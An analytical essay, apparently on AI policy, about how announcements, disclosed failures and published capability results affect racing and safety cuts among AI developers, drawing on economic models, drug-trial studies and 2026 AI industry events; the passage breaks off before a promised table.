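Suppose Cedar, the start-up, will have a product in six months, and 100 businesses want a supplier. If Cedar says nothing, 60 sign with Ash and Cedar gets the other 40. If Cedar announces its product, only 30 sign with Ash at its usual price, which earns Ash $10,000 from each, or $300,000. Ash might respond with a discount that persuades 80 to sign but earns it only $5,000 from each. That would bring in $400,000, so Ash offers the discount, and Cedar gets 20 customers instead of the 40 it would have had by saying nothing. But if Ash could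 win those 80 only by accepting $3,000 from each, it would earn $240,000, so it would keep its usual price and Cedar would get 70 customers by announcing.

Cedar should therefore announce only when Ash would find it too expensive to respond. Gerlach finds that entrants do not always announce, and that staying silent in some cases gives the best result for firms and customers combined. But customers alone might be better off if announcements were banned. When nobody can verify the entrant's claims, some entrants announce vaporware, and Gerlach shows that this can benefit customers. In the example, customers would get the same discount after a false announcement as after a true one, if Ash believed it.

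Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm point out that Gerlach deals mainly with announcements that can be verified. An AI start-up could rarely prove its release date, so an incumbent would have to decide how seriously to take it. The incumbent's response also matters for safety. A discount changes neither the release date nor the testing, so it is not racing in the sense used here. But an AI company with an unreleased model could also sign customers first by releasing the model early.

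### Disclosing failures instead of dates

Laboratories can also tell each other what didn't work. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms considering the same kind of project, which may be worthless. Each firm runs its own tests, which can prove that the project is bad but never that it is good. If the project is good, the first firm to invest takes the whole prize. A firm whose rival hasn't invested can't tell whether the rival is still testing or has found a flaw and quietly given up. This doubt makes firms wait longer before investing.

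In this model, firms that share their failures learn faster and invest sooner, but they don't make better decisions. In one of the article's numerical examples, the project has an even chance of being good and investing costs 70% of the prize. If two firms make all their failures public, they invest at time 0.53, unless a test has failed by then. If they keep all their failures secret, neither invests before time 1.06. In both cases, a firm invests only when it puts the chance of success at exactly 70%, so it makes no profit on average. Out of 100 such projects, 50 of them bad, firms invest in about 21 bad ones however much they disclose.

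Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that a government that worries more than firms do about bad investments would want firms to keep their failures private, because it would prefer them to invest later. This result weakens the case that openness slows a race, but it depends on identical firms and a prize that goes entirely to the winner.

Disclosure does affect the outcome when the firms disclose at different rates. A firm that hides its own failures but sees its rival's has an advantage, and the firms' combined profit is highest when one discloses and the other does not. Raising both firms' disclosure by the same amount can then reduce that profit. Suppose investing costs 60% of the prize, Ash discloses none of its failures and Birch discloses half. By the article's formulas, a rule that makes Ash disclose half and Birch disclose all lowers their combined expected profit by about a sixth if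 the loser gets nothing, but raises it by about 3% if the loser gets 30% of the prize. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore recommend making the competition less severe before promoting disclosure.

These results concern failures that firms can prove. If firms could invent failures, each would try to discourage its rivals by claiming that the project was hopeless, so nobody would believe such claims.

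### Letting a rival find the dangers

Being second can also be an advantage. If Ash and Birch build similar systems, Birch can learn from what happens when Ash releases first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now, or test it and perhaps release it later. If the system is unsafe, releasing it reveals the danger immediately, and the firm withdraws it and pays for some of the damage.

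Suppose Ash's and Birch's systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. Safe systems earn a total of $100 million per period. Unsafe ones lose a total of $100 million before their makers withdraw them. If both firms release at the same time, they split the profit or loss equally. Testing for one period would reveal any danger. A firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market when the other joins it.

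| Ash's expected profit ($ million) | Birch waits | Birch releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Ash waits | 22.5 | 13.5 |
| Ash releases now | 21.5 | 17.5 |

Ash and Birch each do best by copying the other. If both wait, they find out whether the systems are safe and have a 45% chance of splitting $100 million. But if Ash expects Birch to release now, it should release too, because otherwise it would join the market later with only a 30% share. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

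An announcement could prevent such a race. If Ash says it will wait and Birch believes it, Birch will wait too, which gives Ash good reason to keep its promise. Birch still has some reason to doubt the announcement, because Ash would want Birch to wait even if Ash secretly planned to release.

If the first firm keeps 75% of the market instead of 70%, no such promise can work. Ash would earn $23.75 million by releasing alone, which is more than it earns if both wait, so each firm releases immediately whatever it expects the other to do. A difference of a few points of market share can therefore determine whether a promise to wait works. The size of the first firm's advantage in AI is uncertain. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci expect it to be large, because early users supply data, good models help to build their successors, and AI assistants that have learned a customer's habits are hard to replace.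 But software developers on OpenRouter took up new models quickly, which is evidence against a large advantage.

If the systems are more likely to be unsafe and the tests are weaker, Birch may instead want to do the opposite of Ash. Suppose the first firm again keeps 70%, but the systems have a 60% chance of being unsafe, and tests would catch only 70% of unsafe systems. If Ash waits, Birch can expect to earn $8 million by releasing now, or $4.7 million by waiting. If Ash releases now, Birch can expect $10 million by releasing too, or $12 million by waiting to see what happens to Ash. So if Birch had expected Ash to wait, an announcement that Ash will release now slows Birch down.

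The chance to learn from a rival can also make each firm wait for the other to release first. If tests caught 80% of unsafe systems instead of 70%, neither firm would release now, although their combined profit would be higher if they did. The public may still be better off, because Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that it is usually best for both firms to wait when an unsafe system would do great harm to society. Their model assumes that a release quickly reveals whether a system is dangerous, and that the firm can withdraw it. If the danger appeared slowly, Birch would learn less by waiting and would have more reason to rush.

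### A compulsory wait after the announcement

Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that it would backfire if a government tried to slow a race by making firms wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it.

In Qi's model, two firms develop systems that become better and safer the longer they work on them, although progress gradually slows. In the numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. A firm with no competitor would release at time 2.40, when its system had reached 91% of the best possible quality. With two firms, releasing first becomes as profitable as releasing second at time 0.38, when quality is only 32%. The best release time for society is 2.64, because the firms do not bear all the harm a poor system causes.

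Qi concludes that both firms release at time 0.38, and sees support for this in the clustering of AI releases. But under the model's formulas, a firm whose rival releases at 0.38 would earn about 40% more by waiting until 2.40 than by releasing at the same time. The model therefore predicts one early release and one late one.

Under a compulsory wait between announcement and release, both firms must wait equally long, so whichever announces first will also release first. The firms therefore race to announce. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, because reviewers have to examine a fixed version of the system. Qi concludes that the firms will announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release on the same date as they would without the rule, but with less developed systems.

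That last step does not follow. A firm that announces at time *a* and waits for a period Δ earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × v(q(a)) × s

where *r* is the rate at which later profits lose value, *v(q(a))* is what the system is worth at the quality it had when the firm announced it, and *s* is the firm's market share. The wait multiplies these earnings by e^(−rΔ) whether the firm is first or second. It makes leading and following less valuable in the same proportion, so they become equally profitable at the same time as before. The firms announce when they would otherwise have released. Qi's appendix cancels this factor and arrives at the original condition, but then states the earlier date anyway.

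The problem shows up in Qi's numbers. For a wait of 0.19, Qi has the firms announce at time 0.19. A firm that announced first at that point would earn 0.117, while one that let its rival go first would earn 0.211, so neither would want to announce that early.

To see the effect of the assumption about development, suppose that competing firms would release in month 10 without a rule, and that the government imposes a three-month wait.

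| Case | Announcement | Release | Development before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None required | Month 10 | 10 months |
| Development stops: Qi's conclusion | Month 7 | Month 10 | 7 months |
| Development stops: what the equations imply | Month 10 | Month 13 | 10 months |
| Development continues: Qi's conclusion | Month 10 | Month 13 | 13 months |
| Development continues: what the equations imply | Month 7 | Month 10 | 10 months |

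If firms can keep improving a system during the wait, they can announce in month 7 that it is complete, finish it while they wait, and release it in month 10 as before. The rule then changes only the date of the announcement. If development has to stop during the wait, they can't do this, and the rule delays the release by three months. Qi treats the end of development as the reason a wait would do harm, but in the model the wait delays the release only if development ends.

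Whether development would stop during the wait depends on the rule. Qi compares the wait to drug approval, during which a company can't change the drug, and to China's system of filing AI services with the government before release. An AI developer could leave the submitted model unchanged but improve the filters around it, or fix faults that reviewers found. If half the wait were useful for development, the firms in the example would announce in the middle of month 8 and release in the middle of month 11, again with ten months' worth of work done.

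The wait could still lead firms to announce earlier if announcing first were valuable in itself, for instance because it attracted investors. A firm would get that benefit immediately, while the rule would delay its profits from sales. But the effect would probably be small, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, a three-month wait lowers the value of those profits by only about 2.5%.

A wait shorter than the firms' normal development time therefore does not improve the system they release, because it leaves the first firm's 70% share intact. As Qi acknowledges, it can still give reviewers time to reject a dangerous system. It can also give others time to prepare for the system. Qi recommends improving quality directly through a minimum standard, which prevents firms from getting ahead by releasing a poor system. In the model, such a standard can move the release all the way to 2.64 if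 regulators know where to set it and can measure whether a system meets it.

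## How firms react to learning they are ahead, level or behind

A release date shows Birch when Ash plans to act, while a report on Ash's progress, such as a test score or the news that a training method works, shows how the two laboratories compare. After seeing such a report, Birch might abandon a project, carry on as before, or drop safety work to catch up. Economists and AI researchers have modeled these responses. The best evidence on some of them comes from drug companies, which have to publish the results of many of their trials.

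### Two pieces of news in one report

When Ash reports that a new method works, Birch learns that the method is feasible, which is a reason to invest, and that Ash is ahead, which may be a reason to stop. Suppose the method would cost Birch $30 million to develop and, if it works, would be worth $100 million to whichever laboratory finishes first. Before the report, Birch thought the two were level, so it gave itself an even chance of finishing first. Afterwards, it knows that the method works, but it puts its chance at 40% if Ash is slightly ahead and 20% if Ash is far ahead.

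| Birch's initial confidence that the method works | Expected revenue before the report | Afterwards, if Ash is slightly ahead | Afterwards, if Ash is far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20 million: stays out | $40 million: invests | $20 million: stays out |
| 90% | $45 million: invests | $40 million: invests | $20 million: stops |

The same report can lead a rival to start a project, stop one, or change nothing. It is most likely to encourage rivals if they had doubted that the goal was possible and the reporting firm's lead is small. If everyone already expected someone to reach the goal, rivals mainly learn how far ahead the reporting firm is.

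Firms that can choose what to publish will consider how rivals will react. Ding describes two 2026 papers on this choice. Shao, Wu and Zhang study milestones that show rivals both that a technology is feasible and that they are further behind, and find that firms disclose these milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger. Kocourek and Kováč work out when news of a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. An earlier paper by Kocourek, *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021), found that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly. If firms mostly publish the milestones that discourage rivals, requiring them to publish the rest would add news that is more likely to encourage rivals.

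### Why a leader might publish its results

In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2004) models a firm that reaches the halfway point of a project before its rival. The leader can abandon the project, continue in secret, or continue and publish its halfway results. Publishing costs a little, and a firm about to quit would not pay that cost, so the rival learns from the publication that the leader intends to continue. But the rival can also use the results to improve its own work.

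Suppose each laboratory gives its halfway result a score from 0 to 100. If the score is 40, the finished product will be worth between $40 million and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. Finishing costs $60 million, and if both laboratories finish, each earns 80% of what its product is worth. Birch has a score of 40, so it expects a product worth $70 million. It should finish if it thinks Ash will quit. If it is sure Ash will finish, it expects to earn only $56 million and should quit.

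Now suppose Birch can close a quarter of the gap between its own score and any better score Ash publishes. If Ash publishes a 60, Birch improves to 45, expects $58 million, and quits. If Ash publishes a 90, Birch improves to 52.5, expects $61 million, and continues. Ash can therefore gain by publishing a fairly good result, but should keep a very good one secret. Gill finds this pattern when competition is weak and finishing is moderately expensive, unless rivals can learn very little from what the leader publishes. Under these conditions, a developer's published results may understate its lead.

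In Gill's other cases, a leader that continues makes the same choice about publishing however good its result is. If finishing is cheap and competition is not too strong, the rival will continue whatever the leader publishes, so the leader stays silent. If finishing is very expensive, the leader continues only with a good enough result, and publishing it always deters the rival. If competition is strong and costs are moderate, the rival already assumes the leader is continuing, so the leader can deter it without publishing.

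Gill suggests that Boeing may have used this strategy. In December 2002 the company announced the concept for a new airliner, the 7E7, which was due to enter service in 2008. A press release the next month described the plane's official designation as a sign of Boeing's "commitment". In June 2003 Boeing added that it would build most of the main structure from composite materials, which it had selected after months of study. Competitors learned that Boeing was serious, but also which materials it had chosen.

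Since frontier AI laboratories rarely consider leaving the market, a rival's published results are more likely to make them drop a single project.

A firm's willingness to publish can also depend on when it succeeds. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms working on a first stage that may turn out to be impossible. A firm that solves it early publishes the solution and collects the reward for being first, but one that solves it late withholds the solution because its rival may be about to give up. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) had already reported that firms announce early successes and suppress later ones.

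A laboratory's silence also affects whether its rival believes a method can work. Suppose Birch initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a method can work, and that if it can, each laboratory has about a 10% chance of getting it to work in any month. After six months without success, Birch's own failures would reduce its confidence to 35%. If Birch also knows that Ash would have published a success, Ash's silence reduces it further, to 23%. So where laboratories normally announce successes quickly, a long period without announcements can lead some of them to abandon an approach. Song and Zhao find that two competing firms may even be less likely to finish a project than one firm working alone, because each gives up too soon for fear of being behind.

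Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs along the way. AI developers who believe the winner will gain an enormous advantage may therefore publish less about how they are trying to win.

### When every developer knows the standings

So far, Birch has been deciding whether to invest. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) instead models how much safety work competitors will drop. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally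 bad for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who succeeds when η is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when η is 1.

Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − η). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

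s − Δ ≤ s(1 − η), or s ≤ Δ/η

The leader therefore chooses full safety if the gap Δ between it and its rival is larger than η. Otherwise, it chooses a safety level of Δ/η, which falls as the rival gets closer.

Suppose two laboratories, Ash and Birch, are racing. Ash has a capability of 1.2, and enmity is 0.9. If Birch's capability is 0.48, the gap is 0.72, so Ash chooses 80% safety and the chance of disaster is 20%. If Birch's capability is 1.11, the gap is only 0.09, so Ash chooses 10% safety and the chance of disaster is 90%. If each laboratory knew only its own capability, Ash would choose 63% safety in both cases, and the chance of disaster would be 37%. Publishing their capabilities would therefore make the race safer if the gap is wide and far more dangerous if it is narrow.

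Averaged over all possible gaps between teams, public knowledge can be better or worse than secrecy. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams. A higher μ means capability matters more relative to safety shortcuts, because dropping all safety work adds at most 1 to a team's performance.

| Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
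|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are private, weak teams take the risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams take risks if they are close in capability, and such pairs remain fairly common. Making capabilities public therefore doubles the danger in the first row. In the last row, lower enmity makes the trailing team less eager to overtake the leader, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

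Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements. They also found that the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. They thought AI researchers were close to that position at the time, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Laboratories that regularly test their own models know much more about where they stand than those researchers did.

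Capabilities are fixed in this model, so a laboratory that learns it is behind cannot respond by buying more chips or hiring more researchers. The results apply to safety work, but not to spending or release dates, the other two parts of racing.

### How much a small lead matters

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best performance always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the model to leave room for luck. They had states in mind, but their equations apply equally to laboratories. If *k* is performance, which is still capability minus safety, the chance that Ash beats Birch is

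P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_Ash − k_Birch)))

where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.2, Ash wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 88% if it is 10, and almost always if it is 50. Ash chooses its safety to make its expected payoff as large as possible:

s_Ash × P + (1 − η) × s_Birch × (1 − P)

Cutting safety raises *P* but makes a win worth less. Solving these equations for the earlier example, with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.9, gives the following chances of disaster.

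| Decisiveness | Narrow gap (0.09) | Wide gap (0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 10 | 77% | 35% |
| Unlimited: the best performer always wins | 90% | 20% |

At a decisiveness of 2, shortcuts improve the odds of winning so little that two closely matched laboratories both choose full safety. The wide gap is then slightly more dangerous, because Birch cuts its safety to 78% and sometimes wins by luck. So a wide gap makes the race safer only if a small advantage improves the odds of winning enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

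Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three settings as the earlier model, in which nobody knows any capability, each side knows only its own, or everyone knows both. The race is never more dangerous when nobody knows any capability than when each side knows its own. Making capabilities public has two opposing effects, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, *m*. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge makes the race safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 would give a laboratory a 65% chance of winning.

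Public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer when decisiveness is low, meaning that luck plays a larger part in who wins. As luck becomes more important, two laboratories that know they are level soon have much less to gain by cutting safety, so both do more safety work. When capabilities are private, a laboratory doesn't know whether its rival is close, so it changes its plans less.

It is unclear which side of the line AI competition falls on. In the market for today's AI models, decisiveness looks fairly low, since developers on the OpenRouter marketplace spread their work over several companies' models, and AI assistants kept gaining users as their rivals launched products. But a laboratory that expects the first AGI to give its owner a lasting advantage may think a lead of a few months decides everything. The theoretical models' predictions depend on what competitors believe, so the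 same test score could calm a laboratory competing for subscriptions and alarm one that thinks it is competing for AGI.

A roadmap could also change decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when researchers know which steps lead to success, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough that the US government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it increased its spending drastically. A research plan that explains which approach works may make extra effort pay off more reliably for everyone, and so make the race more decisive, whereas a benchmark score mostly shows the gap between laboratories.

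In the basic model, only the winner's safety affects the risk, but in practice both laboratories release systems. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too. Each laboratory then has less reason to be careful, because its caution sets back only itself but benefits both. If both laboratories' safety matters equally and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, the 20% risk in the middle row of the earlier table rises to 56% when the best performer always wins.

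Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. In two of them, a government tried to show that it was ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The boast was false, but the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Also in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which people around the world could observe. The United States sped up its own program and had a satellite in orbit four months later.

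There was no such race in the other two cases. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have accepted a treaty that bars them from doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a wide and well-known gap. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke its rivals into doing the same.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have raced to build missiles if the Soviet Union had been able to prove it was far ahead. Sputnik gives some reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union did prove its lead in satellites and the United States still rushed to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating the satellite gap as small. But part of the evidence for a small gap is how quickly the United States caught up, which American officials could not have known in October 1957. There is only one case for each combination of gap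 size and openness, which is too few to settle the question.

### How drug companies use each other's results

Public records of drug trials let researchers see what companies do after hearing about a competitor. Companies test a new drug on people in several phases. Phase 1 checks its safety on 20 to 100 people, and phase 2 tests whether it works in several hundred patients for up to two years. Only a quarter to a third of the drugs that enter phase 2 go on to phase 3, which is larger.

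Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D investments following competitors' voluntary disclosures*, used project-level data to study how companies responded when competitors disclosed that they had started early trials. Companies invested less in a therapeutic area after such news from a strong competitor in that area, and more after news from a weak one. This is what one would expect if a strong competitor's news mainly reveals its lead, and a weak competitor's news mainly reveals the promise of the field. The response also depended on the strength of the company hearing the news and the relevance of the disclosure. Announcing the start of a trial is more like publishing a roadmap than announcing a trial's results is, so this evidence is unusually close to the AI case. But the companies chose what to disclose, and may have done so when they expected it to help them.

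*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the two kinds of news. If a drug works, others with the same mechanism of action, meaning that they act on the body in the same way, probably will too. Drugs in the same therapeutic class may act differently but compete for the same patients. The table shows the percentage-point change in a company's chance of starting a phase 2 trial after a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the number of other trials that succeed or fail.

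| Results of other phase 2 trials | Same mechanism of action | Same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 | −1.08 |
| More failures | −1.17 | +1.86 |

In drug development, a success encourages companies that are trying the same mechanism and discourages those that want the same patients. A failure does the opposite. All four effects are small, but they are in the direction that theory predicts. Among AI developers, the two groups are largely the same, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build similar models and sell them to many of the same customers. One laboratory's success therefore both encourages and discourages the same rivals.

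The study also looked at a US rule that took effect in 2017 and made companies report more of their trial results, including those of drugs that regulators never approved. The share of completed phase 2 trials with results reported within two years rose from 68% to 78%. Most of the increase came from failures, where the share rose from 60% to 75%. Companies also slowed down. The median length of a phase 2 trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. Before the rule, companies followed nearly 70% of phase 1 trials with another trial within a year, but afterwards they did so for fewer than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

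Cunningham and colleagues think that companies were waiting to learn from each other. Suppose a drug trial costs $40 million and has an even chance of earning $100 million, so starting it now is worth $10 million on average. A competitor is already testing a similar drug. If that drug works, the company's own chance of success rises to 90%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 10%. A company that is sure to see the competitor's result can wait and run its trial only if the competitor succeeds. Waiting is then worth $25 million on average, or $22.5 million if the delay reduces the value by a tenth. If the competitor will keep its result secret, waiting is worth only $9 million, which is less than starting now. So companies have a reason to wait when they know that others will have to report.

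Comparing trials before and after 2017 cannot prove this, because other changes might also have slowed trials. For example, many trials that began after the rule were still running when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals. More specific evidence is that from 2017, but not before, companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when many trials in a related area had finished but not yet reported results. A general rise in costs would not explain why companies held back when results were due.

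Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, studied an earlier US law that from 2007 required companies to publish the designs and results of their trials. In data covering 24,608 project-years (one project observed for one year) between 2002 and 2012, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project after the law. To test whether the law was the cause, Hsu and colleagues compared diseases studied mainly by companies with diseases studied heavily by university researchers. The second group already had plenty of public information, because medical journals had announced a registration requirement in 2004 and university researchers want to publish in journals. Suspensions rose more for the diseases studied mainly by companies, as expected if the law was the cause, and companies also started fewer new projects for those diseases.

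Before the law, companies became less likely to suspend a project when competitors suspended theirs. They could see that a competitor had stopped, but not why. Once the law required companies to publish the details, a competitor's failure made other companies more likely to stop. This suggests that an AI laboratory that cancels a project without explanation could encourage its rivals to continue, while publishing evidence that the approach failed might lead them to cancel too.

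Hsu and colleagues found that patients suffered fewer serious side effects from the drugs of the companies most affected by the 2007 law, but the number of active projects grew more slowly. The rough estimates of what each change meant for public health are similar in size. The law's large effect is somewhat surprising, because regulators hardly enforced its reporting requirements. Cunningham and colleagues note that only about 40% of trials reported results within a year. Either a modest amount of new information was enough to change companies' decisions, or something else caused part of the change.

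In a similar case, US regulators in 2019 ended an exemption that had let some medical device manufacturers keep reports of harm out of public view, and released 6 million of those reports. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mostly because companies reacted to information about their competitors' products.

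Competition also affects what companies publish. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that a competitor's recent drug approval made a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. If AI developers behave similarly, some will publish less when a rival pulls ahead. It would then be harder to judge the gap from what they publish, just when rivals most want to know it.

### From drug trials to model releases

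Openness may slow competition less among AI developers than it did in the drug studies. Most drugs tested on people fail, so laws that force companies to publish all their results mainly release bad news about feasibility. AI developers largely choose which research results to publish, and they have more reason to publicize a method that works than a disappointing training run. The most relevant figure is therefore probably the 1.65-point rise in new drug trials after successes with the same mechanism. If AI companies had to publish their failures too, the effect might be closer to that in the drug industry.

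News of a rival's success is also more useful to an AI laboratory than to a drug company. A newly approved drug usually has at least five years of exclusive rights in the United States, which limits what competitors can gain by learning from it. An AI laboratory that hears of a successful method can often try its own version without waiting for a patent to expire. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) studied how competitors in open contests set new records, and used contests that hid solutions for an initial period to test the effect of disclosure. It concludes that sharing solutions can speed up progress at the frontier, because competitors can then build on the best one. While solutions are hidden, they have to refine their own work, which is usually behind the best, or attempt a large leap past a record they cannot see. However, a roadmap may reveal only that a solution exists,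 without the details that competitors see in a contest.

An AI laboratory loses more by waiting than a drug company does. A drug company that delays a two-year trial by three months to see a competitor's results adds an eighth to the total time, but an AI laboratory that waits three months may miss much of the period in which its model would have been among the best. A laboratory is therefore more likely to wait before making a large, slow investment, such as a data center designed for one training method, than before releasing a finished model. If Ash announced that it would publish the results of an expensive experiment in June, Birch might well postpone its own similar experiment until then.

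Drug companies can also trust what their rivals publish more than AI laboratories can. They must register many of their trials in a public database and say in advance what they will measure, and they can be fined $10,000 a day for failing to report. An AI laboratory can look at its model's scores before choosing to publish the benchmark on which it does best, so rivals learn less about how far ahead or behind they are.

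Finally, a trial result reports something that has already happened, while a release schedule only states a company's plans. A competitor learns little from a planned release date about whether a method works unless it already knows what the model will be able to do. The drug evidence therefore applies better to research milestones and test results than to product dates, where the main question is still whether a rival will try to release first.

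## Safety warnings that also reveal progress

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic warned that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Like a drug company's trial results, news of this progress could encourage or discourage competitors. But Anthropic had a reason to publish the warning either way, because the people who maintain the software needed to know.

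Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It described some flaws that the maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without helping attackers in the meantime. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model.

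### How OpenAI responded

Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview, as Ding recounts. On April 14, before the interview, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was opening its program for security professionals to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

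OpenAI had started the program in February, although the timing makes this look like a reply to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 9 that OpenAI was already finalizing a cybersecurity product, and two days is very little time to develop one from scratch. Giving defenders a modified version of an existing model is also different from rushing out a more capable one. Ding warns against counting such defensive steps as acceleration.

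OpenAI's next major model, code-named Spud, would be better evidence of racing. In late March, before journalists reported Anthropic's leaked draft, Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished Spud's pretraining, the long first stage of training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, Altman expected a very strong model in "a few weeks" and was closing the video app Sora to free computing capacity. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, reported that Altman was also giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital and building data centers.

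If these decisions had come in late April, many people would have blamed the warning for them. "A few weeks" is also too vague to show whether OpenAI later released Spud ahead of schedule. To find out whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans, an outsider would need the company's internal schedules from before and after the leak and the announcement.

A mathematical project offers clearer evidence of OpenAI responding to news of others' progress. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company had begun the effort only on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged having heard a rumor that it later understood to be about work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster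 and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. TVP World reported that OpenAI denied having seen that work before it was public. Buckmaster told Scientific American that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after hearing about the pair's work. In either version, a rumor was enough to redirect a laboratory's research within days, though bringing forward a frontier model would cost far more than redirecting a mathematical project.

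### What a rival infers from a warning

Ding models a laboratory, Ash, that must choose between warning the public and keeping its progress from a rival, Birch. Ash has tested an unreleased AI system and knows whether the tests produced evidence of a danger, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and how much it would cost to publish the evidence safely. Ash can stay silent about a danger but cannot invent one. If it publishes a warning, defenders start repairing the weakness, and Birch decides whether to bring forward its next research investment.

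The warning proves that the danger exists without stating how advanced Ash is. Birch's gain from accelerating after a warning is

v − c − h

where *v* is the business Birch would win by moving earlier, *c* is the ordinary cost of doing so, and *h* is the added risk of rushing now that the danger is confirmed. Birch has more to gain if Ash is advanced. In Ding's numerical example, *v* is 10 if Ash is advanced and 0 if it isn't, while *c* and *h* are 3 each. Birch should therefore accelerate if it puts the chance that Ash is advanced at 60% or more. Ding writes this threshold as

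u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

where *v_H* and *v_L* are the two values of *v*.

Advanced laboratories find dangers more often. In the example, 70% of all dangerous findings come from them, so if every finding became public, Birch would accelerate each time. But Ash chooses whether to publish. It receives a return *b* from warning, pays the reporting cost *k*, and loses *K* if Birch accelerates. If Birch accelerates after a share *x* of warnings, Ash publishes when

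k ≤ b − Kx

An advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to protect, so its loss *K* is 3, compared with 1 for any other laboratory. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold dangerous findings more often. The table shows the results for a return of 4 and reporting costs spread evenly between 0 and 12.

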